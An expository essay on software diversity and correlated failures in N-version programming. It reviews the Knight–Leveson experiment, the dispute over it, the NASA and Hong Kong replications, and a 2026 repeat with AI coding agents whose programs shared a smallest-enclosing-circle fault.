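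Inputs can be hard for reasons unrelated to how people think. Bishop describes coincident failures between programs whose internal faults were unrelated. As with the alarm described earlier, a wrong value for one condition affected the output only when all the other conditions were false. The rest of the calculation therefore hid the faults in both versions on most inputs and exposed both on the same few. Suppose the other conditions are all false on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and two versions compute the remaining condition wrongly with independent probabilities e₁ and e₂. The versions visibly fail with probabilities e₁P₀ and e₂P₀, so if their failures were independent, both would fail with probability e₁e₂P₀². The actual probability is e₁e₂P₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high. If P₀ is 0.01, the failures coincide 100 times as often as independence predicts.

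In a NASA experiment that Bishop also reviews, programs had to identify faulty motion sensors before computing an acceleration. Two different bugs in this step tended to cause failures at the same moments, when a sensor's status changed. Two programmers can therefore make different mistakes and still have their programs fail on the same input. Comparing the outputs will usually catch such cases if the outputs are detailed enough.

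The model gives averages over all the versions that authors might write, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Bishop reports that, for pairs of faults from the reactor-protection programs, the ratio of actual to predicted coincident failures ranged from far below one to far above it. In some of the pairs with ratios far below one, one fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other could only turn it into a 0. Since the right output was always 0 or 1, the two faults could never make both versions wrong at once. Nobody designed the programs to have this property, and a user couldn't count on it.

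### Two kinds of author

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population of authors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to authors who work in different ways, for example with different languages or methods. Each kind of author has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that a version of each kind fails is

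E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one kind of author tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose each kind of version fails with probability 0.1 on its own 1% of inputs and never elsewhere. If both kinds have the same 1%, the two versions fail together on one input in ten thousand, as before. If half of those inputs are shared, double failures are half as common, which is still 50 times the rate independence predicts. If none are shared, the two never fail together, which is better than independent versions would do.

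Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance before building the programs. But in their extended model, even with a positive covariance, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. Forced diversity (making versions differ on purpose) is therefore worth trying when the two kinds of author are about equally good. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) uses both models to study AI-written programs, including pairs of an AI-written and a human-written one.

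Diversity can make up for only so much unreliability. Suppose A versions fail with probability 0.1 on the hard 1% of inputs, and B versions fail on the same inputs with probability 0.5. Two A versions both fail on one input in 10,000, but an A and a B both fail on one in 2,000. A second A version is therefore the better choice, even though it resembles the first. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that two methods that are each inferior to A and B may form the best pair if they tend to fail on different inputs. With three versions under a majority vote, mixing methods can even make the system worse. Choosing well requires knowing where each method tends to fail, and people seldom know that in advance.

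### How many versions a group is worth

More versions give more chances to catch an error, but correlated versions add less than their number suggests. A common summary is the effective number of versions. Let ρ be the correlation between two versions' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For N versions that are equally reliable and equally correlated,

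N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same cluster tend to give similar answers (*Cognitive Cells*, 2026). If versions are independent, the share of them that are right varies less from one input to the next as N grows. Correlation between versions limits this reduction, and N_eff is the number of independent versions whose share would vary as much. With ρ = 0.5, three versions are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.8. However many versions are added, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

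In the estimation experiments above, 30 samples from one model were typically equivalent to about 1.1 independent samples on three of the four question sets, and 30 samples from different models were equivalent to 1.65.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives an exact result for three voters, each right with probability p above one half, under a standard model of correlated votes. The majority is right with probability

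p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

If each vote is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time when the votes are independent, 91.2% when their correlation ρ is 0.5, and 90% when ρ is 1, in which case voting adds nothing. The paper applied the formula to trading signals from language models and measured a correlation of 0.96. The majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the votes had been independent.

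The effective number is a convenient warning against simply counting votes, but it can mislead when failures are rare. Lee and Eckhardt list how many of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together on each of a million test inputs. From their counts, the average correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.018, so the formula gives three programs an effective number of 2.9, which suggests they are nearly independent. Yet a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 1.5 for three independent programs with the same average failure rate. The correlation was small because almost all the inputs were easy for every program, while the failures were concentrated in the few that were not. Voting was still worthwhile, since its failure rate was 19 times lower than that of a single program.

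Eckhardt and Lee doubted from the start that a single correlation number could describe shared errors, because the probability of such errors varies with the input. In one of their hypothetical examples, five versions reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts more than a hundred-thousandfold. In another, a majority vote is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse with more, because some inputs make most versions fail. If θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.6, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time on that input, and a larger vote is wrong more often. The effective number of versions can't reflect this decline, because it never falls as versions are added.

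The formula also doesn't account for whether wrong outputs match. If four of ten versions return the right total and the other six each return a different wrong one, the right total is still the most common. *Cognitive Cells* makes this point about open-ended tasks, where a baseline must allow for how widely the wrong answers are scattered. If someone accepts an answer only when all versions agree, instead of taking a vote, adding a version can only lower the chance of accepting a wrong answer, but it also raises the chance of having to stop because the versions disagree.

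### Estimating how often versions are wrong together

The numbers in these formulas have to come from running versions on tasks with known answers, and those tasks should resemble the ones in question. The share of agreed answers that are wrong is the simplest figure to measure and the most useful. If 300 agreed answers are all correct and the tasks are a fair sample, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. That is often enough for an ordinary calculation, but it doesn't support a claim of one error in a million.

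Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show how much a reliability estimate can depend on the assumption that versions fail independently. They imagine three versions that run once a second and vote on the result, each with a failure probability of one in a million per run. If the versions are independent, the system's failure probability is about one in a hundred million per hour. If they are not, it could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour. Testing whether two versions almost never fail together would take about as long as testing the reliability of the whole system, so assuming independence avoids that work only by leaving the assumption unchecked.

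### Shared errors or merely hard questions

Researchers usually report dependence between failures as an excess over some baseline, and the baseline is open to dispute. Ron and colleagues compare 429 coincident failures with the 115 expected from each program's overall failure rate. Nogueira and colleagues compare the gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Neither baseline accounts for some inputs being harder than others.

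Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the choice of baseline can decide whether models show excess correlation. If only accuracy matters, two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong on a fraction p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of questions. But if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will exceed this figure without any special connection. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using a baseline that gave each question its own difficulty. Most of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

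This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because difficulty is itself an estimate. If nearly all the models get a question wrong, it is classified as hard, even if they fail because they learned the same falsehood. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this problem using models that predict people's incomes. A group of random forests, models built from many decision trees, looked uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their correlation appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of models, for which the same cases weren't hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise deciding beforehand what the baseline may explain, and reporting results for several reasonable baselines.

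Whether the baseline should account for task difficulty often makes no difference to someone deciding whether to trust an agreed answer. The two versions discussed earlier are each right 90% of the time and both wrong on 7% of tasks. A baseline that ignores difficulty predicts 1%, which leaves a large excess, while one that accounts for the hard seventh of the tasks predicts 7%, which leaves none. Either way, 4.6% of agreed answers are wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, authors fail independently on each input, yet double failures are still frequent. A finding of "no excess correlation beyond difficulty" therefore does not justify multiplying the failure rates.

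The distinction matters when the tasks change. If the failures come from difficulty, an error rate measured on routine files won't apply to a batch full of missing rates and unusual payments. In the example, when the same two versions agree, their answer is wrong 4.6% of the time on the usual mix of tasks and about 77% of the time on hard tasks alone.

The cause of a shared error also matters when the insurer wants to improve the check. If two samples from one model share a habit that other authors don't have, the remedy is to get the second version from a different model or a person. If the task is hard for every available author, another author will help much less. The insurer would do better to make the task easier by stating in the specification how to handle missing rates, or to work a small case by hand.

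## The Knight and Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Engineers were already using pairs of programs in aircraft and railway signals when Knight and Leveson set out to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier groups had written multiple versions of programs, but none had designed an experiment around that question. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two of the earlier experiments assumed an output was correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they would have missed any identical wrong outputs. Some earlier findings had already cast doubt on independence. Kelly and Avizienis had found 21 related faults in one experiment, and another researcher had reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

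### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The task originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, along with many parameters, and decides whether each of 15 conditions holds, for example whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the 15 answers in a 15-by-15 table and uses the table to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run therefore produces 241 yes-or-no values (15 conditions, 225 table entries and the launch decision). A program failed a test if it got any of them wrong or crashed.

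The oracle was a 28th program, which researchers had written in Fortran for an earlier experiment and run on several million test cases. Knight and Leveson had it rewritten in Pascal and reviewed it line by line. If it shared a fault with all 27 student programs, the experiment would have missed that fault, and the true number of coincident failures would be higher than they reported.

After each program had passed its own set of 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million random inputs. The runs used fifteen computers on and off from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about twenty years of use.

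Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. The 21 students who estimated the reliability of their own programs had expected worse, with a median estimate of 95%. One program had 9,656 failures, about half of all the failures in the experiment.

### Counting the coincident failures

If the programs fail independently, their individual failure rates are enough to predict how often they will fail together. Let pᵢ be the probability that program i fails on a random input. The probability that none of the 27 fails is then

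P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

Let P₀ be the probability that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ the probability that exactly one fails. Two or more fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, P would be about 0.000126 for the failure rates in the experiment, or about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

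To rule out chance, they calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of coincident failures and n is the number of inputs. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count under independence, here about 11, so z is the number of standard deviations between the observed count and the predicted one. Chance alone produces a z above 2.33 less than 1% of the time. The experiment gave 100.51, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

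The z is so large because of both the number of tests and the size of the effect. With 10,000 inputs, the same tenfold excess would have given a z of about 10. The tenfold excess is more useful than the z for deciding whether to rely on a second version, but it is an average over very different pairs. Knight and Leveson list the shared failures for every pair of one Virginia program and one Irvine program. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates by the number of tests gives the number of shared failures expected under independence.

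| Virginia program (failures) | Irvine program (failures) | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 20 (936) | 2 | 325 |
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 12 (427) | 0.03 | 71 |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 8 failed on 323 inputs. Program 20 also failed on all of them, so it could not have corrected any of program 8's errors, while program 24 was right on all of them. Nobody could have known beforehand which of the two would be the better check. A shared teacher does not explain the overlap, because every common fault in the first analysis appeared at both universities.

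### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. The shared faults tended to come from gaps in knowledge, while the faults peculiar to one program were often slips. For example, one student's function returned no value along one path, so it passed on whatever was in memory, and the program failed 607 times.

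Four students made the mistake described earlier of comparing cosines instead of angles. Others made mistakes when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This fault caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. The cosine fault caused far fewer shared failures. Each program that had it failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but two or more of those programs failed on the same input only eight times. Counting shared faults is therefore a poor way to estimate shared failures.

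The students who made the shared faults knew what they had to compute but misunderstood the geometry or the computer's arithmetic. Knight and Leveson judged that none of these faults came from an unclear or inconsistent passage in the specification, which they had already rewritten once.

At least two things could explain why so many of the surviving faults were shared. Some parts of the task may be harder than others, an idea that Eckhardt and Lee turned into the difficulty function. Or programmers may also make many unrelated slips, but compilers and tests remove most of these and leave the misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, screening versions before comparing them makes each one more reliable but raises the proportion of remaining faults that are shared.

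Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that shared misconceptions explained only some of the correlated failures. Others came from apparently different mistakes, some of them in unrelated parts of the programs. The researchers concluded that certain special cases in the input cause difficulty at several points in the solution. They doubted that minor changes in working conditions would help much.

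The missile task may exaggerate this effect, because one true condition often hides a wrong value for another, as in the alarm example. Bishop calculates that such masking could by itself raise coincident failures tenfold or a hundredfold, and suggests that the task could be "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. The tenfold excess therefore may not hold for other computations.

### The objections and the replies

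The sharpest critics were Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Avizienis objected even to the word "experiment", arguing that it implied a repeatable procedure. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had published the procedure and the specification, so anyone could repeat the experiment. Ron and colleagues later repeated it with coding agents in place of students.

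Avizienis dismissed the programs as classroom work. His group at UCLA had employed paid programmers, who worked in pairs for twelve weeks of the summer. Knight and Leveson replied that those programmers were students too, and that they could not see why pay or two extra weeks would change the mistakes people share. In their own experiment, the faults of a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none, though this single case is weak evidence. Bishop describes an experiment with more experienced people, the reactor-protection project mentioned earlier. Comparing its three programs exposed seven faults, all from gaps in the requirements and none from design, and two of the seven affected two programs. However, the task was simple and the quality control was good.

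The critics also called the method casual because it did not impose a particular way of developing the programs. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of N-version programming and that their rules on communication were the same as UCLA's. They also pointed to the quality of the results, noting that in Kelly's earlier UCLA experiment the average program failed on 27% of the inputs and the average group of three failed on 20%. They admitted that Kelly may have chosen those inputs to be hard, which would make the comparison unfair.

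The critics had a better case on this point than the reply suggests. In a later flight-control experiment, Lyu and He used a stricter process in which a coordinator sent every specification correction to all teams and checked that they had acted on it. No fault spread to more than two of their twelve versions, according to Bishop, and after the final acceptance test about 0.05 faults remained per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 in the Knight and Leveson programs. Careful management evidently reduces the number of shared faults, but the stricter process did not make voting dramatically more effective. After the first of two acceptance tests, an average group of three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version, and Knight and Leveson's programs had done at least as well on a different task.

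Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that life-critical software needs more, but explained that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 cases were only meant to screen out unsuitable ones. They doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults, since people who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In a separate study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. UCLA's own figures suggest the same, although the numbers are tiny. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, 2 were identical, as were 2 of the 11 found afterwards.

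The dispute over what counts as a failure matters more to somebody checking a calculation. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two of its programs failed, while Joseph argued that the group gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Joseph's distinction is the right one for the insurer, but it made no difference to the vote. When a member of Knight's department at Virginia reran the vote separately on each of the 241 values, the results were the same. Voting value by value would have corrected two programs that were wrong in different places, so the programs must have been wrong in the same places. They may still have differed on some of the 241 values, so a strict comparison of complete outputs might have caught some of these cases.

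Finally, the critics said that UCLA had obtained different results, because it had found only one pair of identical faults in its six programs before acceptance and one pair after. Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, not faults, and that UCLA had published no test of independence. The collinear-points fault and the cosine fault show why the distinction matters.

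Knight and Leveson wrote that independence did not hold for this task, that other tasks might turn out differently, and that engineers should put off using N-version programming in crucial systems if the safety analysis had assumed independence. This conclusion was narrower than either side of the dispute sometimes made it sound, and it did not say that the method fails. In their experiment, groups of three programs under a majority vote failed on about 0.00004 of the inputs, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. That improvement would please most people who need a correct spreadsheet, but it is too small to justify a claim that a system meets the standard in US aviation rules, under which a critical failure was acceptable only if it happened less than about once in a billion hours.

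### The NASA programs

Knight and his critic Kelly both took part in a larger study soon afterwards. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) examined the 20 motion-sensor programs mentioned earlier, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. After more than 900,000 tests, the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

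How much voting helped depended heavily on the state of the sensors. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated average failure rates for six sensor states from the study's data. The table gives them as failures per million inputs.

| Sensors already failed | Another sensor fails | Single version | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
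| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Bishop puts the overall improvement at only about a factor of four and attributes this to near-identical faults, which came largely from misunderstandings of the specification or the problem. The improvement depended heavily on which programs were combined. Between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three, depending on the operating mode, produced no failures, while one in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

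*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports milder results for twenty equivalent programs. It lists 61 distinct faults, of which less than 12% were positively correlated. Some similar faults appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most of these were trivial and easy to find by testing. Only two of the seven similar faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Proper testing may therefore leave few shared faults, but the remaining ones are hard to find by testing.

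### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that a project would do better to build three ordinary versions and have them vote than to spend its whole budget on one excellent program. He reasoned that voting reduces failures by more than the best development methods do for a single program, even after allowing for failures the versions share. He expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

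Littlewood and colleagues tested that expectation on existing data. They removed the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from the 19-fold reduction given earlier to 7-fold after they removed the four worst programs, then rose to 59-fold after they removed ten, so the general trend supports Hatton. The NASA data mostly show the opposite trend. In the three states where single versions were most reliable, the gain from voting was at most five-fold.

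The voting figures rest on very few failures once ten programs are removed, and Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that better versions may be more or less dependent than worse ones, and that it is very hard to tell in advance which. This undermines Hatton's general claim but does not establish its opposite. In 2001, Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that when Sha compared one carefully made program with three that vote, given the same limited time and money, the single program was almost always better.

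### The same task seventeen years later

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the NASA sensor task, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the finished programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and the other four failed 2,760, 1,351, 618 and 2 times.

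Only two pairs failed together, one on 25 inputs and the other on 32. Both pairs included the same badly written program, whose programmers had typed in some results for a particular test case instead of computing them. Cai and colleagues take the low number of coincident failures as support for N-version programming. The 57 observed are fewer than the roughly 62 that independence predicts from the four failure rates, so these programs would have passed Knight and Leveson's test of independence.

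That total combines excesses and shortfalls that partly cancel out. The programs with 618 and 1,351 failures failed together three times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Under the same assumption, the programs with 618 and 2,760 failures would have failed together about 17 times, but they never did. The program with 2,760 failures failed only in exceptional sensor states, where the program with 618 rarely failed. With only four faulty programs, a different mix could easily have produced an overall excess.

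The faults corrected during development are less reassuring, because the Hong Kong students repeated several mistakes that American students had made in 1985. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and both groups made similar errors in setting initial values. The most common fault, found in 13 of the 34 programs, was in the part that displays results, which was the easiest part of the task. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers neglected it because it was easy. An input can therefore have a high value of the difficulty function because programmers give too little attention to an easy part of the task.

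Independence is also harder to test in more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. They would fail together about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not show any coincident failure. So although experiments of this kind can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, they cannot establish it for programs that hardly ever fail.

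Programming contests let researchers study many more programs than any class could write. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) draws on more than 2.5 million programs submitted from around the world to a contest website for over 1,500 tasks. The site automatically checked each program and told its author whether the answer was right. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) applies the difficulty models to 36,123 programs submitted for one of these tasks.

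With a collection of that size, researchers can measure the difficulty function directly by counting the share of programs that fail on each input. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs allowed them to measure that share only in steps of nearly four percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish an input on which one programmer in a hundred fails from one on which nobody does. But researchers have less control over the contest programs, because entrants work without supervision and can correct and resubmit their programs after seeing the site's verdicts. The programs are therefore not a sample of careful first attempts like those the students at Virginia and Irvine handed in.

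## The same experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in June 2026, with coding agents in place of the students. They ran five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with two to six language models each, for a total of 23 combinations. Each combination wrote the missile-defence program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal, which made 69 attempts.

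Ron and colleagues kept the 1986 rule for counting failures and again ran every program on a million random inputs. They wrote a new reference program in Python to supply the correct outputs and checked it with 82 tests of the boundary cases in the 15 conditions.

### Which programs got through

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. All six of Cursor's programs passed, as did 13 of 15 from Claude Code, 11 of 15 from Codex, 10 of 18 from OpenCode and 8 of 15 from Gemini. Of the 21 failed attempts, 12 didn't produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and only four returned a wrong output. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

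Of the 48 programs that passed, 27 never failed in the million tests. Eighteen failed between 100 and 1,000 times, two failed fewer than 100 times, and one failed 10,469 times. A program with that failure rate has only about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. Several of the experiment's main figures depend on this one program.

### One group of shared failures

The programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test gives a z of 29.2 for this difference, which rules out chance.

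Sixteen of the paper's programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. Two others, including the worst program, failed on all of those and on further inputs of their own. Another pair shared ten failures, which brings the number of inputs on which more than one program failed to 429. The last faulty program shared no failures. Nearly all the overlap therefore comes from one group of 18 programs.

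The excess looks much larger when Ron and colleagues analyse each language separately.

| Programs | Number | Coincident failures expected | Observed | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 48 | 115.4 | 429 | 3.7 | 29.2 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 | 17.5 | 80.7 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 | 85 | 186.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 | 155 | 253.3 |

The paper attributes the lower pooled figure to the greater variety of the combined programs, but the counting method explains much of the difference. The observed count is the number of inputs on which at least two programs fail, so once two programs fail on the same 419 inputs, a third that does the same adds nothing. The third program does raise the expected count, which grows with the number of pairs. Two independent programs that each fail on 419 inputs in a million would both fail on an average of 0.000419² × 1,000,000, or 0.176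 inputs. Rust has eight programs that each fail on 419 inputs. They form 28 pairs, and 28 × 0.176 gives the 4.9 in the table. Combining the languages creates many more pairs but barely changes the observed count, so the ratio falls. The high ratios for individual languages are therefore not evidence that programs in the same language share more faults than programs in different languages.

The worst program further distorts the pooled ratio. It fails so often that, if failures were independent, its chance overlaps with the other programs would account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincident failures. Without that program, the expected count would be about 31, the observed count would still be 429, and the ratio would rise from 3.7 to about 14. The student programs included a similar outlier, which supplies about 70% of the expected count in that experiment. The agents' lower ratio, 3.7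 compared with the students' 10, therefore does not show that agents fail more independently.

### Measuring the overlap between two programs

A measure for single pairs avoids some of these problems. Ron and colleagues use φ, which is the same correlation between failures as the ρ in the formula for the effective number of versions, calculated for one pair at a time. If two programs fail on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the inputs and both fail on a fraction p₁₂, then

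φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

φ is 1 only if the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. If either program never fails, the denominator is zero and φ is undefined.

φ is defined for 158 of the 907 pairs of programs from different agent systems. It is exactly 1 in 87 of these (55%) and zero or negative in 50. Among pairs from the same system, φ is 1 in 34 of 52 (65%). Programs in different languages also often failed together, with φ equal to 1 in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs for which it is defined. Of the 16 programs with identical failures, four are in Python, four in Pascal and eight in Rust.

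These percentages exclude pairs in which at least one program never failed, which are the pairs a user would most want. With those pairs included, about 10% of pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 15% of pairs from the same system. This slightly favours using different systems, but the pairs are far from independent, because 16 programs account for 120 of the 121 pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

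A low φ can also be misleading. The worst program failed on all 419 shared inputs, so it couldn't have corrected any error made by the 16 programs. Yet its φ with each of them is only about 0.2, because most of its failures were on other inputs.

A φ of 1 on one set of inputs doesn't prove that two programs behave alike on all others. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reports a rerun of some of the agents' programs, using data from Ron that differ slightly from the paper's. Two programs that had each failed 421 times were run on five new sets of a million inputs each. Their failure counts matched on one set and differed by one or two on the others, so their faults are nearly the same.

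### The wrong circle

The shared failures come from conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 picks sets of three radar points with a fixed number of other points between them. It is true if at least one set, in the specification's words, "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. Condition 14 also requires that some set of three fit inside another circle.

To decide whether three points fit, a program can compare the radius of their smallest enclosing circle with the limit. Princeton's programming assignment *Smallest Enclosing Circle* defines this circle as the one of minimum radius that contains all the points. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. If one does, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the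 circumcircle is larger.

Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5). The smallest enclosing circle has the longest side, from (0, 0) to (4, 0), as its diameter, so its centre is (2, 0) and its radius is 2. The third point lies well inside it. The circumcircle has its centre at (2, −3.75) and a radius of 4.25. If the limit is 3, the points fit, and this set doesn't make condition 9 true, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't fit. The error gets worse as the triangle gets flatter. With the third point at (2, 0.1), the circumcircle's radius is about 20, while the smallest enclosing circle still has a radius of 2.

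Ron and colleagues give an example from a Pascal program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The program sensibly starts by checking that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the allowed circle. But it then computes the circumcircle anyway and rejects sets of points that would fit inside the allowed circle.

This basic mistake caused few failures partly because condition 9 is true if any set of points is too spread out, so the wrong answer about a flat triangle makes no difference when another set really is too spread out. A program with only this fault has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A single test using a flat triangle and a suitable limit, with the expected answer worked out by hand, should have exposed the fault in all 18 programs.

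### Whether the specification is to blame

Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults doesn't support this well. The specification asks whether the points can be contained in a circle of a certain size, and it never mentions a circle through all three. The phrase "within or on" might have suggested the circumcircle, but all 48 programs were written from the same text, and 30 of them didn't fail on these inputs. The fault resembles those shared by the student programmers, which Knight and Leveson attributed to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues also describe most of the rarer faults as plain implementation errors. One program used a wrong formula for the circumradius, and another measured the distance to a line segment instead of the infinite line the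 specification asked for.

The specification does have one real weakness, in conditions 3 and 10, which test whether an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε. The glossary lets programmers measure the angle clockwise or anticlockwise. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, because an angle less than π − ε in one direction is greater than π + ε in the other. But the programs must compare numbers to six significant digits, so the choice can affect the result.

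Suppose ε is 3 and the angle is 0.141591 radians. The first threshold is π − 3, or 0.141593, so the angle is smaller and the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.141594 and the second threshold is 6.141593. To six significant digits both are 6.14159, so the angle isn't greater and the condition doesn't hold. A program could therefore follow the specification and still disagree with the reference program. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs failed this way.

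But this ambiguity can explain very few of the coincident failures. Eight Rust programs failed on exactly the 419 inputs, and Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, so anything else can explain at most ten of the 429 coincident failures.

An instruction in the specification to use the smallest enclosing circle would probably have prevented the circle fault. But someone would have had to foresee the mistake, and the specification would then have included part of the solution that authors were meant to work out themselves.

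### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues tried a majority vote with each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

The group of 18 programs explains almost all of this result. A vote fails on the 419 shared inputs if at least two of its three programs belong to that group. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, each with 30 possible outsiders as the third program, and 816 ways to choose all three from the 18. That makes 153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 failing trios, or 31% of the total. Another 46 trios fail because they contain the pair that shared ten failures. The remaining 11,844 never fail, which matches the number that Ron and colleagues report.

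Voting therefore removed nearly every failure that occurred in only one program, including about 10,000 from the worst program. It did little about the circle fault. On the 419 inputs, a program picked at random fails 37.5% of the time and a vote of three fails 31%, so voting removed only about a sixth of those failures.

A pair of programs that stops whenever their outputs disagree does better, as in Bishop's calculation. Two programs picked at random from the 48 both fail on an average of 57 inputs per million, so they can agree on a wrong output at most that often. If the first program has the circle fault, a second picked at random has a 64% chance of not having it, and enough test inputs would then reveal the difference.

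### Agents and students on the same task

The next table compares the two experiments, with failures given per million inputs. The figures for two programs failing together are averages over all possible pairs, calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Failures of an average program | 698 | 387 |
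| Inputs on which two programs both fail | 13 | 57 |
| Failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Improvement from voting | 19 times | 3 times |
| Improvement without the worst program | 11 times | 1.4 times |

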